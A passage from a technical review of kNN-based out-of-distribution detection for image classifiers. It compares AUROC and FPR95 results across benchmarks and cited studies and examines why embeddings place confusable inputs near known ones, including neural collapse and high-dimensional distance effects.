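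The low error on Textures needs a similar correction in the other direction. About a quarter of the images contain an ImageNet object, yet the ordinary ResNet-50 accepted only 10.9% of the whole collection. The detector must therefore have flagged known objects in at least 15% of the collection. It probably reacted to the look of a close-up pattern as well as to unfamiliar content.

The plants are the cleanest test because only 2.5% of them contain an ImageNet object. The ordinary ResNet-50 accepted nearly 60% of them, and almost all of these were misses. OpenOOD now counts this dataset as far, so the kNN score does not catch an image just because its subject is different. The encoder must also place the image away from the bank.

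### Simple images that land near known ones

The kNN score can miss images that no person would confuse with a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as plain colours, stripes and noise, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images. With DeiT3-B-224, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet-1K, the kNN score failed 15 of the 17 tests and accepted every plain black, white and grey image. With the same type of network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, the score failed two tests and accepted at most 19% of the images in any test. With another transformer that lacked this pretraining, the score flagged every black image but accepted 82% of the Gaussian noise images.

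Handwritten digits can cause the same problem. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, whose classes are animals, plants and everyday objects. The kNN score had an FPR95 of 31.3% on MNIST digits.

Peng and colleagues base their explanation on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of a classifier. The embeddings of each class shrink towards the class average, and the averages spread out as evenly as possible. Nearly all variation between embeddings then lies in a few principal directions, which separate the classes, and very little lies in the many remaining directions, called residual. In the CIFAR-100 network, the principal directions carried 490 times as much variance as the residual ones. Peng and colleagues argue that a digit may resemble a known class in the principal directions and differ from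 it only in the residual ones, where even an unusual deviation is too small to affect the total distance.

In an invented example, a typical ID input lies 0.30 from its k-th neighbour in the principal directions and 0.02 in the residual ones, while a digit lies at 0.30 and 0.06. By Pythagoras, their total distances are almost the same, at 0.301 and 0.306. But if the residual distances of ID inputs have a standard deviation of 0.005, the digit's residual distance is eight standard deviations above the typical value.

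Their method, Dual-Space KNN, measures the two parts separately:

1. Scale the bank vectors to length one, and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most.
2. Split each vector's deviation from the bank average into a principal and a residual part. Add the average back to each part and scale the results to length one, which gives two banks.
3. Split a new input in the same way and compute a kNN score in each bank.
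4. From each score, subtract the mean score of ID inputs and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Average the two results.

In the example, the digit's principal part scores 0 and its residual part scores 8, so its average is 4, while a typical ID input scores about 0. On the real CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 on MNIST fell from 31.3% to 2.3%. Average FPR95 over seven OOD datasets fell from 36.8% to 26.7%.

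The result varies greatly between encoders, however. These are the FPR95 figures of Peng and colleagues for MNIST with three networks trained on CIFAR-100:

| Encoder | kNN | Dual-Space KNN | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 31.3% | 2.3% | 0.01% |
| DenseNet-101 | 1.6% | 5.5% | 62.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.5% | 54.9% | 19.1% |

On the WideResNet, where Dual-Space KNN gained most, the energy score already caught nearly every digit. On DenseNet-101, plain kNN did better than Dual-Space KNN. On ResNet-18, Dual-Space KNN still missed more than half of the digits.

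These differences also count against neural collapse as the main cause. Peng and colleagues describe ResNet-18 as the less collapsed network, yet the plain kNN score missed the most digits there. They also state that contrastive training often produces stronger collapse than ordinary training, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the kNN score's FPR95 on MNIST from 24.2% to 6.5%. Residual directions hold useful information in some networks, but the degree of collapse does not predict where the plain score will fail.

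Their proof shows that errors vanish as the spread of ID scores shrinks to zero, but it assumes a fixed gap between the average ID and OOD scores, and that gap is in doubt for difficult inputs. The proof also bounds only the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, not the number of OOD inputs the detector misses.

On ImageNet-1K, with an ordinary ResNet-50, Dual-Space KNN lowered FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants from 62.6% to 47.0% but raised it on Textures from 11.9% to 15.9%. It also raised FPR95 from 64.9% to 74.5% on ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a classifier was confidently wrong about them. Giving the residual directions more weight improves detection of some outliers and worsens it for others, and a developer with only ID data cannot tell in advance which kind the detector will encounter.

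## How much worse is the score on confusable images?

With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the kNN score's AUROC falls from 0.90 on far outliers to 0.71 on confusable images. Other detectors also do worse on confusable images, at least partly because OpenOOD v1.5 sorted its ImageNet datasets by difficulty. Finding out how much of the fall is specific to nearest-neighbour distance requires comparing the kNN score with other scores on the same classifier.

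### Near and far results on the same classifiers

Zhang and colleagues ran 20 scores on networks with ordinary training. The table compares the kNN score with energy and the maximum softmax probability ("softmax" for short), the highest class probability the classifier gives. ImageNet-200 has 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes and the same OOD datasets. The values are AUROCs, averaged over the datasets in each group.

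| ID dataset | Network | kNN near | kNN far | Softmax near | Softmax far | Energy near | Energy far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.759 | 0.895 |

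On both ImageNet datasets, the kNN score beats softmax and energy on far images but loses to both on near ones. Among all scores with ImageNet-1K results, it ranks 7th of 19 on far images and 15th on near ones. On ImageNet-200, it ranks 2nd of 20 on far images and 9th on near ones.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, however, the kNN score has the highest near AUROC of all 20 scores. Its AUROC drops by only 0.023 from far to near images, compared with 0.027 for softmax and 0.036 for energy. With CIFAR-100, softmax and energy do slightly better on near images than on far ones, and all three scores have almost the same near AUROC.

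Confusable images are harder for most scores, but not for every score on every dataset. The kNN score's larger loss occurs mainly on ImageNet.

### Seven ImageNet classifiers

The ImageNet-1K row describes a single network. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, measured 18 existing scores on seven ImageNet-1K classifiers while testing an add-on score for confusable inputs. They used the same five OOD datasets as OpenOOD v1.5. Their AUROCs without the add-on were:

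| Classifier | kNN near | kNN far | Softmax near | Softmax far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.686 | 0.903 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.730 | 0.932 | 0.781 | 0.866 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.779 | 0.924 | 0.783 | 0.823 |
| Swin-T | 0.714 | 0.892 | 0.768 | 0.863 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.739 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.784 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 0.867 |

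The kNN score did better than softmax on far images with all seven classifiers but worse on near images with five, although the difference on ConvNeXt-B is tiny. Its performance also dropped more from far to near images with every classifier, by an average of 0.18 compared with 0.09 for softmax.

On average, the kNN score's AUROC fell by 0.085 more than softmax's between far and near images. Its better results on far images account for 0.053 of that difference, and its worse results on near images for only 0.032. A small gap between the two groups doesn't by itself make a score a good choice. On ConvNeXt-B, softmax lost just 0.04, but mainly because it did poorly on far images. Energy did even worse on that network, with an AUROC of 0.65 on near images and 0.53, barely better than guessing, on far ones.

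The individual datasets give a clearer picture. These are averages over the seven classifiers, calculated from Shin and Kim's results:

| OOD dataset | Group | kNN | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Near | 0.651 | 0.715 |
| NINCO | Near | 0.801 | 0.802 |
| iNaturalist | Far | 0.888 | 0.888 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 0.888 | 0.847 |
| Textures | Far | 0.938 | 0.820 |

The kNN and softmax scores tie on NINCO and on the iNaturalist plants. On NINCO, kNN beat softmax with ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-T and lost with the other four networks. The kNN score leads on far images because of Textures and OpenImage-O, and it trails on near images almost entirely because of SSB-hard.

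The reversal against energy on ResNet-50 is even narrower, because it depends on Textures alone. The kNN score reached 0.975 there and energy reached 0.887, which gave the kNN score the higher far average. Energy did better on the other four datasets, including the plants and OpenImage-O, so without Textures it would have been ahead in both groups.

The kNN score's larger loss is a more robust result than the reversal. Even if NINCO is the only dataset used to represent confusable images, the kNN score's average AUROC is 0.10 lower on them than on far outliers, compared with a drop of 0.05 for softmax.

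### Tuning and the number of classes

Part of the kNN score's loss may come from the way Zhang and colleagues chose k, a setting that softmax doesn't have. They tuned k on a small set of OOD images held out from the test. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these validation images came from Tiny ImageNet, a near dataset. For ImageNet, they came from OpenImage-O, a far dataset, so the tuning favoured a k that suits far outliers.

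The two ResNet-50 results suggest how much the settings matter. Shin and Kim obtained exactly the same softmax AUROCs as Zhang and colleagues, so the classifier was evidently the same. Yet their kNN score reached only 0.686 on near images instead of 0.711, while the far results differed by just 0.001. The difference must come from how each team ran the neighbour search, such as the choice of k or bank size. Better settings might therefore recover some of the loss on confusable images, but the 0.025 gap between the teams is small compared with a fall of 0.19.

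The number of known classes appears to matter more. With a ResNet-18 and the same OOD datasets, the kNN score's near AUROC was 0.816 for the 200 classes of ImageNet-200 and 0.650 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. The softmax score's AUROC also fell, but less, from 0.833 to 0.724. The two networks were trained separately, so the number of classes may not explain the whole difference. Still, a new image has many more known images to resemble when the bank covers five times as many classes.

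### What the error rates count

AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a working detector has only one. *OODD*, which builds on the kNN score, has FPR95 figures for the same ID datasets and types of network as OpenOOD v1.5:

| ID dataset | kNN near | kNN far | Energy near | Energy far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 24.3% | 61.3% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.2% | 53.7% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
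| ImageNet-200 | 60.2% | 27.3% | 60.2% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet-1K | 70.9% | 34.1% | 68.6% | 38.4% |

*OODD* defines these numbers as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, but they probably follow the reversed convention of OpenOOD v1.5 and give the share of ID inputs that it flags. The numbers for the energy detector on ImageNet-1K match to two decimal places those of Shin and Kim, who used OpenOOD's code.

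Results on the iNaturalist plants support this reading. Sun and colleagues, who count accepted OOD inputs, reported 55.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 with the energy score. Shin and Kim reported 31.3% for the same kind of network and the same source of images. A difference in the roles of ID and OOD inputs would explain a gap of that size.

On this reading of the table, a kNN detector that catches 95% of far images for ImageNet-200 also flags 27% of the known images. To catch 95% of near images, it has to flag 60% of the known ones. Energy flags the same share of known images as kNN when catching near images, and a larger share when catching far images. The kNN score's advantage therefore disappears on near images, but the ranking doesn't reverse as it does on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

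Which score is better can also depend on whether they are compared by AUROC or FPR95. In Shin and Kim's tests with ViT-B/16, the kNN score and softmax have almost the same near-OOD AUROC, but FPR95 is 71% for kNN and 82% for softmax. A developer who has to catch nearly all OOD inputs would clearly be better off with the kNN score on that network, even for confusable images.

### Missed inputs among 10,000

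Sun and colleagues set the threshold from ID data, so their error rates translate directly into missed inputs. Besides the five usual datasets, they tested their contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network on four that they considered hard:

| OOD dataset | FPR95 of the kNN score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five usual datasets | 11.1% |
| LSUN-FIX | 21.5% |
| ImageNet-FIX | 25.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 29.9% |
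| CIFAR-100 | 38.8% |

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance accepted more OOD images on all four hard datasets.

CIFAR-100 is the clearest test of confusable inputs. Its images are in the same style as CIFAR-10's, and its classes include wolves, buses and pickup trucks, which resemble CIFAR-10's dogs, cars and trucks. LSUN-FIX is hard for a different reason. It shows the same kinds of scene as the usual LSUN test, on which the same detector had an FPR95 of 1.8%, but it uses resized photographs instead of small crops. Since the scenes are alike, how the images were prepared must account for much of the 20-point difference.

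Suppose the CIFAR-10 detector receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are OOD. It flags 5% of the 9,900 known pictures, which makes 495 false alarms. It catches 89 of the OOD pictures if they resemble the usual test datasets, but 61 if they resemble CIFAR-100.

The number of false alarms is the same in both cases because it depends only on the known pictures and the threshold. The detector raises 584 flags in the easier case and 556 in the harder one, so someone who saw only the flags would hardly notice a change, even though the number of missed pictures more than tripled. The share of correct flags falls from 15% to 11%, but an operator could find that out only by checking the flagged pictures.

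Lowering the threshold would catch more confusable pictures but also cause more false alarms. If the ImageNet-200 figures do count flagged ID inputs, catching 95 of 100 far outliers would cause about 2,700 false alarms among 9,900 known pictures, and catching 95 of 100 confusable pictures would cause about 5,960, both too many for most systems.

### Can the labels be trusted?

The kNN score's deficit on near images comes mostly from SSB-hard, where Bitterwolf and colleagues put the share of wrongly labelled images at 41.6%.

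If the mislabelled images score like ordinary ID images, their effect is easy to calculate. Comparing them with ID images is then a coin toss, so they contribute an AUROC of 0.5. When a share c of the supposed OOD images has wrong labels, the measured AUROC is

(1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 0.5.

With c at 0.416, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.79 on SSB-hard. The kNN score's average of 0.651 would correspond to a true AUROC of 0.76, and the softmax score's average of 0.715 would correspond to 0.87. Errors of this kind lower both measured AUROCs and shrink the difference between them, so they cannot explain why the kNN score trails the softmax score.

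The errors could favour softmax if it gave the mislabelled images unusually suspicious scores. A classifier may be unsure about a known object that shares a picture with other things, and the benchmark would then credit softmax for flagging a picture it should accept. Shin and Kim's ResNet-50 results suggest that this happens. Softmax flagged 74.5% of ID images in order to flag 95% of SSB-hard, which is its FPR95 under OpenOOD's convention. Even if it caught every true OOD image, it had to flag at least 88% of the mislabelled images to reach 95%, so it gave them more suspicious scores than ordinary known images. The kNN score flagged 86.2% of ID images at the same point, so its result requires almost no such difference. It is unclear how much of softmax's lead comes from this, and the estimate of label errors rests on a sample of 400 images.

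ImageNet-200 offers a partial check. Bitterwolf and colleagues counted objects from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but an ImageNet-200 classifier knows only 200 of those classes, so most of the objects would be correctly labelled OOD. Label errors should therefore be much rarer, yet the kNN score still lost 0.116 between far and near images, compared with 0.068 for softmax. Wrong labels alone are therefore unlikely to explain the kNN score's larger loss.

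### A test on CLIP embeddings

Even when the labels are right, grouping datasets as near or far can mislead, because a dataset that people consider far may lie close to the bank in a particular embedding space. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. They used four datasets that older ImageNet tests treat as far: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places.

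They took 25 validation images from each ImageNet-1K class to form a bank of 25,000, and another 25 from each class as known test images. They scored each test image by its highest cosine similarity to any image in the bank, which amounts to a kNN score with k = 1. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the known test images, then scored 5,000 images from each of the four OOD datasets.

Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images passed. A detector that accepted 95% of images at random would have done about as well.

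De la Jara and colleagues also found that a Places photograph of an igloo duplicates one in ImageNet's validation set, apart from small differences in file encoding. They conclude that the older test is not visually clean, but they say their neighbour test does not estimate how common duplicates are or prove that the datasets are indistinguishable.

Wrong labels cannot explain the result. At least 93.7% of the iNaturalist plants passed, and nearly all of those are OOD. Networks trained on ImageNet's classes do separate them. In Shin and Kim's tests, the kNN score with ViT-B/16 had an AUROC of 0.91 on the plants.

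The CLIP embeddings contain useful information about these images. De la Jara and colleagues also tested MCM, a detector that compares an image's embedding with those of the class names and measures how clearly one name stands out. Its FPR95 on the same four datasets was 42.7%, so the failure comes from combining CLIP with a single nearest neighbour in a fairly small bank. CLIP has to represent everything a caption might mention, such as the setting, the lighting and the type of photograph, and two pictures may be close because they share any of these. A larger k or a full bank might improve the result, but this test included neither.

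De la Jara and colleagues switched to OpenOOD v1.5 for their own experiments, but its far group still contains iNaturalist and Textures. The switch removes the scene collections and the known duplicate, but the iNaturalist plant images are still as close to the bank as before.

Results for one ID dataset are also a poor guide to others. The same researchers tested seven detectors, not including the kNN score, on CLIP across 17 ID datasets. Each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of them.

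### Predicting the loss without labelled outliers

Developers cannot predict from the reference bank alone how much worse the score will be on confusable inputs. In the circle example, the same bank would give an AUROC of 1 for an unknown class around 200 degrees and 0 for one at 12 degrees.

Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, studied how well developers can choose an encoder using only normal data. The systems they studied monitor industrial machines and flag sounds that may indicate a fault. Recordings of faults are rare, so developers may have only normal recordings when they choose an encoder.

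They begin with a lower limit on AUROC. Let m be the difference between the average logarithm of the kNN distance for anomalies and for normal sounds, and let v_in and v_out be the variances of that logarithm for normal sounds and anomalies. If m is positive, then

AUROC ≥ m² / (m² + v_in + v_out).

The limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity with a known mean and variance can fall far below its mean. Here the quantity is the score of a random anomaly minus the score of a random normal sound, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive.

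In an invented example, both variances are 0.05. With a clear separation of m = 0.5, as a far outlier might produce, the formula's lower limit on the AUROC is 0.71, which is a useful guarantee. With m = 0.2, as a confusable input might produce, the limit is only 0.29. Guessing would achieve 0.5, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for such inputs. If the logarithms followed bell curves, the actual AUROCs would be 0.94 and 0.74.

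Only v_in can be measured from normal recordings. A small v_in helps if everything else stays the same, but not when encoders differ, because an encoder that draws all sounds closer together may reduce both v_in and m. Wilkinghoff and Tan compared 208 candidate systems built from four pretrained audio encoders and found that v_in alone did not reliably predict which would detect faults best.

To address this, they create artificial anomalies. In one version, they build each artificial embedding by taking every coordinate from a different, randomly chosen normal embedding. They then use the distances of these artificial points in place of the missing m and v_out. This substantially improved the choice of system. When they also corrected each distance for the local density of the bank, the method chose better systems than the usual approach, which relies on a development set with labelled anomalies.

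That helps in choosing between encoders, but it does not predict how much worse the score will be on confusable images. The estimate depends on how closely the artificial anomalies resemble the real ones. Shuffling coordinates breaks up the combinations of features that normal inputs share, whereas Shin and Kim argue that confusable images activate the features of their predicted class much as known images do. Shuffled embeddings are therefore probably more like far outliers than confusable images.

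A developer would get more realistic stand-ins by withholding a few known classes from the bank and treating them as unknown. Wilkinghoff and Tan tried something similar with sounds from other classes. But an image classifier's encoder has already learned to separate the withheld classes from the rest, so the estimate would be too optimistic unless the developer also left those classes out of the encoder's training.

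## Why do embeddings place confusable inputs close to known ones?

Training determines which differences between inputs an embedding preserves, so leaving a class out of the encoder's training changes where its images fall. An unknown class can end up among known ones because the embedding lacks the information needed to tell them apart, in which case no score computed from it can help. The embedding may also contain that information, but in a form that contributes so little to the total distance that the kNN score barely changes. Both problems produce a low AUROC, but they need different remedies.

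### When the information is missing

A classifier only has to separate the classes in its training set. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and a dog has both. Training does not reward the network for recording how a dog's muzzle differs from a cat's.

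The network classified 95% of the known test images correctly, but its embeddings of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats when plotted along the two main directions of variation. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from a class average, in units of the known data's spread in each direction. Scoring the dogs by this distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

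An encoder that learns without labels can lose information too. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove this using mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁, and the embedding z keeps everything the task needs and nothing else. Then

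I(x₂; z) = 0.

The embedding contains no information about x₂. If x₂ alone determines whether an input is OOD, known and unknown inputs have the same distribution of embeddings, and every embedding-based detector has an AUROC of 0.5.

One study used SimCLR to train a network for detecting unfamiliar facial expressions. SimCLR trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same picture, and a network can match two copies of a portrait without using the expression. Heat maps showed that the trained network responded only weakly to the areas around the eyebrows and mouth.

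The proof assumes perfect compression, which real networks do not achieve. Fano's inequality extends the argument to partial losses. If half of all inputs are OOD, the error rate e of any detector satisfies

H(e) ≥ 1 − I,

where I is the information, in bits, that the embedding holds about whether an input is OOD, and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With no information, e has to be 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 32%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%.

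This limit applies to every possible detector, but I is hard to measure for vectors of hundreds of numbers. A bad result from one detector does not show that I is small. Missing information could explain the AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, but a distance score can also perform that badly when the information is present.

### When the information is outweighed

Suppose an embedding has 512 independent directions, and ID inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in each. An unknown class differs in only one direction, where its mean is 3.

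A detector that looked only along that direction would do very well. The value for a random OOD input minus the value for a random ID input has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) = 0.98,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Distance from the ID mean does much worse. The squared distance is the sum of 512 squared values. For ID inputs, each squared value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of 512 and a variance of 1,024. For the unknown class, the shift raises the mean by 3², to 521, and the variance by 4 × 3², to 1,060. Both sums are close to bell curves, so the AUROC is about

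Φ(9/√(1,024 + 1,060)) = Φ(0.20) = 0.58.

The shift adds 9 to a sum that already varies by 32 (one standard deviation) from one ID input to the next. For a shift of size s in d directions, the same steps give

AUROC ≈ Φ(s² / (2√(d + s²))).

| Number of directions | Size of shift | AUROC along the shifted direction | AUROC of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 512 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
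| 512 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

A shift of 20 adds 400 to the squared distance, far more than the ordinary variation. An input that differs by only 1 in each of 400 directions also has a total shift of √400, or 20. Any one of those directions alone would give an AUROC of 0.76, but distance combines them all and separates the classes almost perfectly. Distance therefore works well for a far outlier that differs slightly from known inputs in many directions, but poorly for a confusable input that differs clearly in a few.

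These figures are approximations for Gaussian data. Real embeddings are not exactly Gaussian, and their directions are not independent. The example also omits scaling to length one and uses distance from the mean instead of from a neighbour. The kNN score would do no better in this setting. The average squared distance to a bank vector is 1,024 for an ID input and 1,033 for an input from the unknown class, and the AUROC is again about 0.58 with k = 50 and a bank of 50,000.

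Ghosal, Sun and Li (2023) describe this weakness of nearest-neighbour detectors in *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They cite an older result that the nearest and farthest points become almost equally distant as random dimensions are added. In one example, the distance between two random in-distribution vectors is about 32, with a standard deviation of only 1. In another, 50,000 random points fill a cube with 2,048 dimensions, and a smaller cube containing a point's 10 nearest neighbours needs edges 99.6% as long as the full cube's. Those neighbours are hardly local, though real embeddings do not fill their space so evenly.

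Their theorem compares the average density of ID embeddings in dense and sparse regions. A kNN estimate can understate the true difference by as much as the error in Zhao and Lai's bound, which grows with the number of dimensions. Using fewer dimensions reduces this possible error, but with too few, the embedding loses the information that separates ID from OOD inputs, and the true difference shrinks. Because the theorem gives only a lower limit, it shows only that detection can fail in many dimensions.

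To reduce the influence of irrelevant features, Ghosal and colleagues trained networks in which each class score uses only the features that contribute most to it. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of far outliers that the kNN detector accepted from 18.5% under ordinary training to 15.0%. The share of confusable (near-OOD) inputs it accepted fell further, from 58.3% to 50.1%. This larger drop fits the explanation that the embedding already contains information that distinguishes confusable inputs from known ones, but irrelevant features outweigh it in the distance. However, the new training also changed the encoder, so it may have added information to the embedding.

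### Measuring each cause

Li and colleagues tried to distinguish the two causes with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on embeddings labelled ID and OOD, which a real detector doesn't have. If even the oracle cannot tell new ID embeddings from new OOD embeddings drawn from the same sources, the embeddings probably lack the information needed to separate them.

Li and colleagues tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K images whose classes do not overlap with those of ImageNet-1K. On the harder collections, the oracle still confused some ID and OOD images. They call the remaining error, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible for any detector that uses those features.

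The oracle is a linear classifier, so calling its error irreducible is too strong. If ID embeddings formed a ball and OOD embeddings surrounded it, the oracle would do no better than guessing, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error is a reasonable estimate of how much information is missing, but not a proven limit.

One study measured the effect of irrelevant directions by applying principal component analysis to in-distribution and out-of-distribution embeddings together. It kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Most of the avoidable error on those networks therefore came from irrelevant directions outweighing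 useful information in the embeddings.

A developer could not choose the components this way, because doing so requires the OOD images. The chosen components also do not transfer from one kind of OOD input to another. With the smaller vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD raised AUROC there but lowered it on Textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, gave the vision transformers little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

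Larger encoders reduce both problems only slowly. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, up to the largest version of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels on a large, varied image collection. Even with that largest model, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. The best of six existing scores also performed worse than the oracle on every network, so the larger networks still contained information that the scores did not use.

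### Neural collapse

Ordinary classifier training can itself make useful directions in the embedding less prominent. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, each class shrinks to its average and the averages spread out evenly. Peng and colleagues blamed this pattern for missed handwritten digits. In neural collapse, the last layer's weights for each class also line up with that class's average, and the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest average (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025, *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*).

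With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane. In general, C classes need only C − 1 directions. A fully collapsed network with 2,048 features and six classes would use five directions, and ID embeddings would not vary in the other 2,043.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that this is especially harmful when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. All the classes share the same general appearance, so recognising that a picture is a slide does not help to tell tissue types apart. Training therefore does not reward preserving the features that distinguish slides from other pictures.

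A linear model illustrates the argument. Each input is x = ya + s, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to class. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix A, and training penalises large weights. The best encoder then responds only to the direction a. Any change δ at right angles to a has no effect on the embedding, because Aδ = 0. An input from another domain that differs from a known one only by δ therefore gets the same embedding.

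Real networks rarely go that far, so Yang and colleagues measure the degree of collapse by effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i. If the variance is split equally among four directions, r is 4. For a ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue, it was 5.2, and only 0.9% of the variance was within classes. For five types of rock, whose photographs vary much more, it was 308, with 90% of the variance within classes.

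### The distance-failure theorem

Yang and colleagues split an embedding z into a part Pz in the class directions and a remainder P⊥z. They assume that the remainder is small, with an average squared length of at most τ². Let ε be the difference between ID and OOD embeddings in the class directions. Their theorem states that

W₁(S(z_ID), S(z_OOD)) ≤ Lε + 4Lτ²,

where S is the kNN score and L, which is at most 1, limits how fast the score changes as an embedding moves. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of scores must move to match the other. In words, if OOD inputs look like ID inputs in the class directions and almost nothing remains in the others, the two groups receive nearly the same kNN scores.

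The proof does not fully support this formula. The τ² term comes from a bound on squared distances, but the kNN score is an unsquared distance, for which the proof gives a term proportional to τ. If τ is 0.1, τ is ten times as large as τ².

Detection can also be good when the difference in scores is small. If all ID scores lie between 0.01 and 0.02 and all OOD scores between 0.03 and 0.04, W₁ is only about 0.02, but the AUROC is 1. Collapse makes ID scores smaller too, so a tiny difference may still separate the groups. Yang and colleagues present the bound as a diagnostic tool, not a precise prediction.

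The proof also assumes that the remainder is small for both ID and OOD inputs. When Yang and colleagues measured it, OOD inputs had a larger remainder than ID inputs in 38 of 40 tests on ordinarily trained networks. The directions outside the class subspace therefore still carried some information about whether an input was OOD, which suggests that this information was outweighed rather than completely lost.

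### Eight single-domain datasets

Yang and colleagues tested eight datasets, each from a single domain. They withheld about a third of the classes in each, using five different splits, and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the rest. The withheld classes served as confusable OOD inputs because they came from the same domain as the training classes. The OOD inputs from other domains were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

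They use the reversed version of FPR95, so the figures below give the share of known images that the kNN score flags when it catches 95% of OOD images:

| ID dataset | Known classes | Effective rank | Classification accuracy | FPR95 across domains | FPR95 within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 99.7% | 13.3% | 40.1% |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 98.4% | 14.9% | 79.1% |
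| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 99.3% | 31.4% | 49.0% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 78.9% | 31.5% | 92.7% |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 90.0% | 31.8% | 69.5% |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 84.8% | 33.9% | 83.2% |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 66.5% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.9% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| Average | | | | 35.0% | 70.3% |

The average AUROC was 0.87 across domains and 0.72 within domains. Confusable inputs were harder to detect on every dataset, and on kidney tissue the detector would have to flag nearly all known images to catch 95% of the withheld types.

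The table does not support the claim that stronger collapse makes inputs from other domains harder to detect. Colon tissue and clothing have the lowest effective ranks relative to their number of classes and also the lowest errors across domains, while rocks, the least collapsed dataset, has one of the highest errors. Classification accuracy tracks the errors better, since the kNN score did worst across domains on the two datasets where the classifier was least accurate. With eight datasets this is only a correlation, but a network that has learned its own classes poorly may also have poor features for detection.

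Harun and colleagues found that collapse can help OOD detection. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight OOD datasets with the energy score. A VGG17 network built to have a more collapsed final stage accepted 65.1% of OOD inputs at that stage and 87.6% at an earlier, less collapsed one. They attribute this to compact classes leaving more room between ID and OOD inputs. The earlier stage was better for learning new classes, with an error of 41.9% compared with 66.4%, which suggests it held information the final stage had lost.

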